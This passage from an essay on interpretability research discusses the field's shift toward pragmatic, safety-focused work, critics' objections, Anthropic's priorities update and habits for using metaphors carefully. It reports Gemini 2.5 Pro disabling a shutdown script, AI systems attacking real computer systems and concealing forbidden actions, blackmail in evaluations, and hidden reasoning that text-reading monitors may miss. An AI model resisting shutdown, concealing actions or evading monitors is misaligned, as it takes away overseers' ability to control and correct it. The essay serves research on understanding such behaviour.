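They also recommend trying the simplest method first. While working through math problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or comply. When they made clear in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model complied every time. Searching the model's activations for a drive to survive would have taken far longer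 and might have found something whose label suggested such a drive.

Some readers objected that this way of choosing projects discourages deep science. One commenter on the post asked people to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict the practical effects of their theories before inventing them. Nanda and colleagues give some evidence for this objection. They advise researchers to drop an exploration that shows no promise after about two weeks, but they also describe a project that began with the vague question "What is the Assistant?" and went a month or two without a clear goal. The researchers eventually found a direction related to the model's usual persona, which suggested ways to make the model harder to manipulate. Nanda and colleagues think such freedom suits teams with unusual access to new models and good judgement about what is interesting.

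*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues instead that interpretability methods take a lot of resources, and on a practical task they have to compete with methods that take fewer and never look inside the model. It warns that the research that survives will be whatever scored well, whether or not it helped anybody understand the model. Nanda and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argue that a task can test understanding, as when researchers give a model a hidden goal and ask another team to find it. But they accept that people can overfit to any task. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" would do well on a test full of such sentences but miss lies that a model tells without writing one.

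Another commenter saw the change as a sign of maturity and quoted Thomas Kuhn's remark that paradigms win by solving problems that practitioners consider acute. In 2020, *Zoom In* had used Kuhn to support the opposite policy, arguing against benchmarks.

### Why the laboratories changed direction

Nanda and colleagues explain the change mostly by pointing to models and results. Newer models show more behaviour worth investigating, such as recognising tests. Progress towards full reverse engineering had disappointed them. Dictionaries left a large error that showed no sign of going away, models compensated for removed parts, and existing methods struggled with long chains of reasoning and the use of external tools. They do not say that a comparison had misled them, and they cannot rule out that full reverse engineering would succeed with more time. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with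 Nanda, reports more starkly that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead" because of technical and practical barriers.

Two of the team's admissions do concern what the framings had encouraged. They stopped using reconstruction error to measure progress, a standard that had come with dictionary learning. They also no longer believe that methods which look inside a model are inherently more rigorous. The team kept much of the old vocabulary but gave up some of the standards of evidence that came with it.

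Anthropic announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the past year it had turned to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models at other levels of abstraction. He gives practical reasons first. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to conceal forbidden actions, and people wanted to know why. Newer models also do more reasoning without writing it down, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems this way, so monitors that only read a model's text may miss more.

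A company can change its priorities for such reasons even if its old framing was sound, so the two announcements are weak evidence against features and circuits. The earlier enthusiasm was also weak evidence in their favor. Seven weeks before Lindsey's post, Cammarata had argued that people could now study neurons and circuits directly. The interest in other levels of abstraction may also be a change of framing, but Lindsey presents it as a change in what the team works on.

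### Working habits

Researchers who try to be careful with metaphors may be no better than the participants in the Addison experiments at noticing how metaphors influence them. The most useful habits are therefore those that leave a written record for others to check.

- State the negative analogy where the term first appears. The workspace paper does this when it lists the features of the brain's workspace that a transformer lacks. A paper on circuits could say equally plainly that the parts may change jobs and that another set of parts might do the same task.
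- Name a result that would make you drop the term, and do so before running the experiment. A team that labels a feature "deception" could agree to withdraw the label if the feature is just as active when the model summarises a novel about a liar, and if removing it leaves the model's own false statements unchanged. The comma-free code had a test of this kind built in.
- Say whether "feature" means something in the model or something in the world.
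- Test the level above or below. Somebody who finds a selective neuron can check whether the other neurons carry the same information without it, and somebody who finds a pattern across many neurons can check whether a few of them are enough.
- Support the claim with at least one result that uses no interpretability terms. Nanda and colleagues consider it weak evidence that a dictionary entry looks meaningful and has causal effects. They are more impressed if adding a direction made from prompts about testing changes how often a model resorts to blackmail, because anyone can count the blackmail.

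Nobody has yet tested whether teams with these habits make fewer mistakes. Most of the habits require a few sentences or one extra experiment. Naming a result in advance is harder, because researchers have to decide what the name means before they know which meaning their data will support.
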